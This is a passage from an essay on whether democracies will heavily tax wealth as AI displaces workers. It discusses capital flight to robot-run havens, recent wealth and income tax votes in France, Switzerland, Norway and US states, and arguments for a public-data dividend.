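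Factories now need skilled workers nearby, which limits where they can be built. Robots could run them almost anywhere, including in international waters. Today's tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can easily put pressure on them, as the United States did to Swiss banks with a 2010 law. A haven full of robots might develop a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax on capital would need worldwide agreement, which they call a tenuous hope. Albrecht adds that agreement would stop owners from moving their capital but could not make them save.

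Governments could tax things that cannot leave the country, such as land. Growiec and colleagues mention taxing energy or basing a company's contribution on its sales within the country. Selling permits before companies build the computers and robots would also make evasion harder. But land and other natural resources earn too little to pay for much redistribution, and a tax based on sales is partly a tax on customers.

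A one-off tax on people who already live in a place is harder to escape by moving. A California initiative drafted in 2025 proposed taking 5% of the wealth of billionaires who were residents on 1 January 2026, even if they left later. Mowshowitz argued in January 2026 that the tax would drive technology companies out, since founders would owe money on shares they could not easily sell. He thinks high income taxes drive away fewer people than wealth taxes do. Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the measure.

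### How people have voted

Recent votes in France suggest that the fear of losing rich residents and their companies already helps block taxes on wealth. The National Assembly approved a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million in February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most deputies absent. The Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October by 228 to 172, although 86% of respondents had supported it in a September poll for the Socialist Party. The 2026 budget did not include the tax.

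In a referendum on 30 November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on the part of any inheritance above 50 million francs. An estimated 2,500 taxpayers were rich enough to be affected, so almost none of the people who voted against it were protecting their own money. Opponents warned that the rich would leave and Switzerland would lose the taxes they already paid. The revenue would have gone to climate protection, which may have put off some voters. But in 2015, 71% had also rejected a milder inheritance tax meant mainly for pensions. Switzerland still conscripts its men, so peacetime service has evidently not persuaded voters to tax large fortunes more.

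Norway has kept its wealth tax of about 1%, although a number of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland after the government raised it in 2022. The tax was a central issue in the September 2025 election, in which the parties on the left, most of which defended it, won 88 of the 169 seats. But voters were choosing a whole government, and the result preserved an existing tax rather than creating a new one.

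American states have gone further with taxes on income. In 2025 Maryland added higher rates for incomes above $500,000, and Washington State raised its tax on large capital gains. That November, about 58% of Colorado voters approved funding school meals through higher taxes on households earning $300,000 or more. In March 2026 Washington's legislature voted for a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, to start in 2028.

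Voters seem most willing to accept a modest tax on high incomes when they like what it funds. Colorado's measure raises only about $95 million a year, and none of these taxes comes near the 60% or 70% rates that followed 1914. These votes don't suggest that peacetime democracies are about to redistribute on the scale of the world wars, though nobody voting had yet lost most of their income to machines.

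### Compensation without a war

Taxes on the rich have sometimes changed without a mass war. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) points out that past policy innovations, such as the welfare state and the income tax, were responses to major economic shifts, and he thinks AI could well lead to another. But income tax rates stayed low until the First World War, so introducing a new tax may be easier than setting a high rate.

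Scheve and Stasavage's compensatory argument depends on the state having imposed a sacrifice that the rich escaped. Job losses from AI could affect far more households than any army has, but companies, not the state, would dismiss the workers. People who lose work to cheaper imports have suffered similarly for decades without winning heavy taxes on the rich.

The argument would be stronger if government policy had helped to cause the loss. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than dividends and capital gains, and since 2025 American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. A campaigner could say that the tax system pays employers to replace people. Robert Peel's case for an income tax in 1842 rested partly on a similar claim.

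There is no evidence of mass job loss so far. Hours worked in American nonfarm businesses were 0.2% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If companies cut jobs gradually or hire fewer young people, there may never be a moment like the announcement of a draft, when millions of families learn at once what the state requires of them.

A different argument for a dividend rests on public data. AI companies trained their models on text and pictures made by a very large number of people, mostly without paying them. On this view, the public already owns part of the product, much as Alaskans own their oil, and a dividend would be a return on its property. This would justify paying everyone, including people who never lose a job. The courts, however, have treated this as a copyright question. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and the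 money was for authors and publishers. Someone who wrote forum posts has no comparable claim. The amount of data a country's people produced also doesn't indicate how large their dividend should be.

Both arguments appeal to fairness, but neither gives people bargaining power. People who have lost their jobs cannot threaten to stop working, and they cannot withhold data that companies have already collected. They could still vote for redistribution, but France's elected parliament rejected the tax even though most people told pollsters they wanted it.
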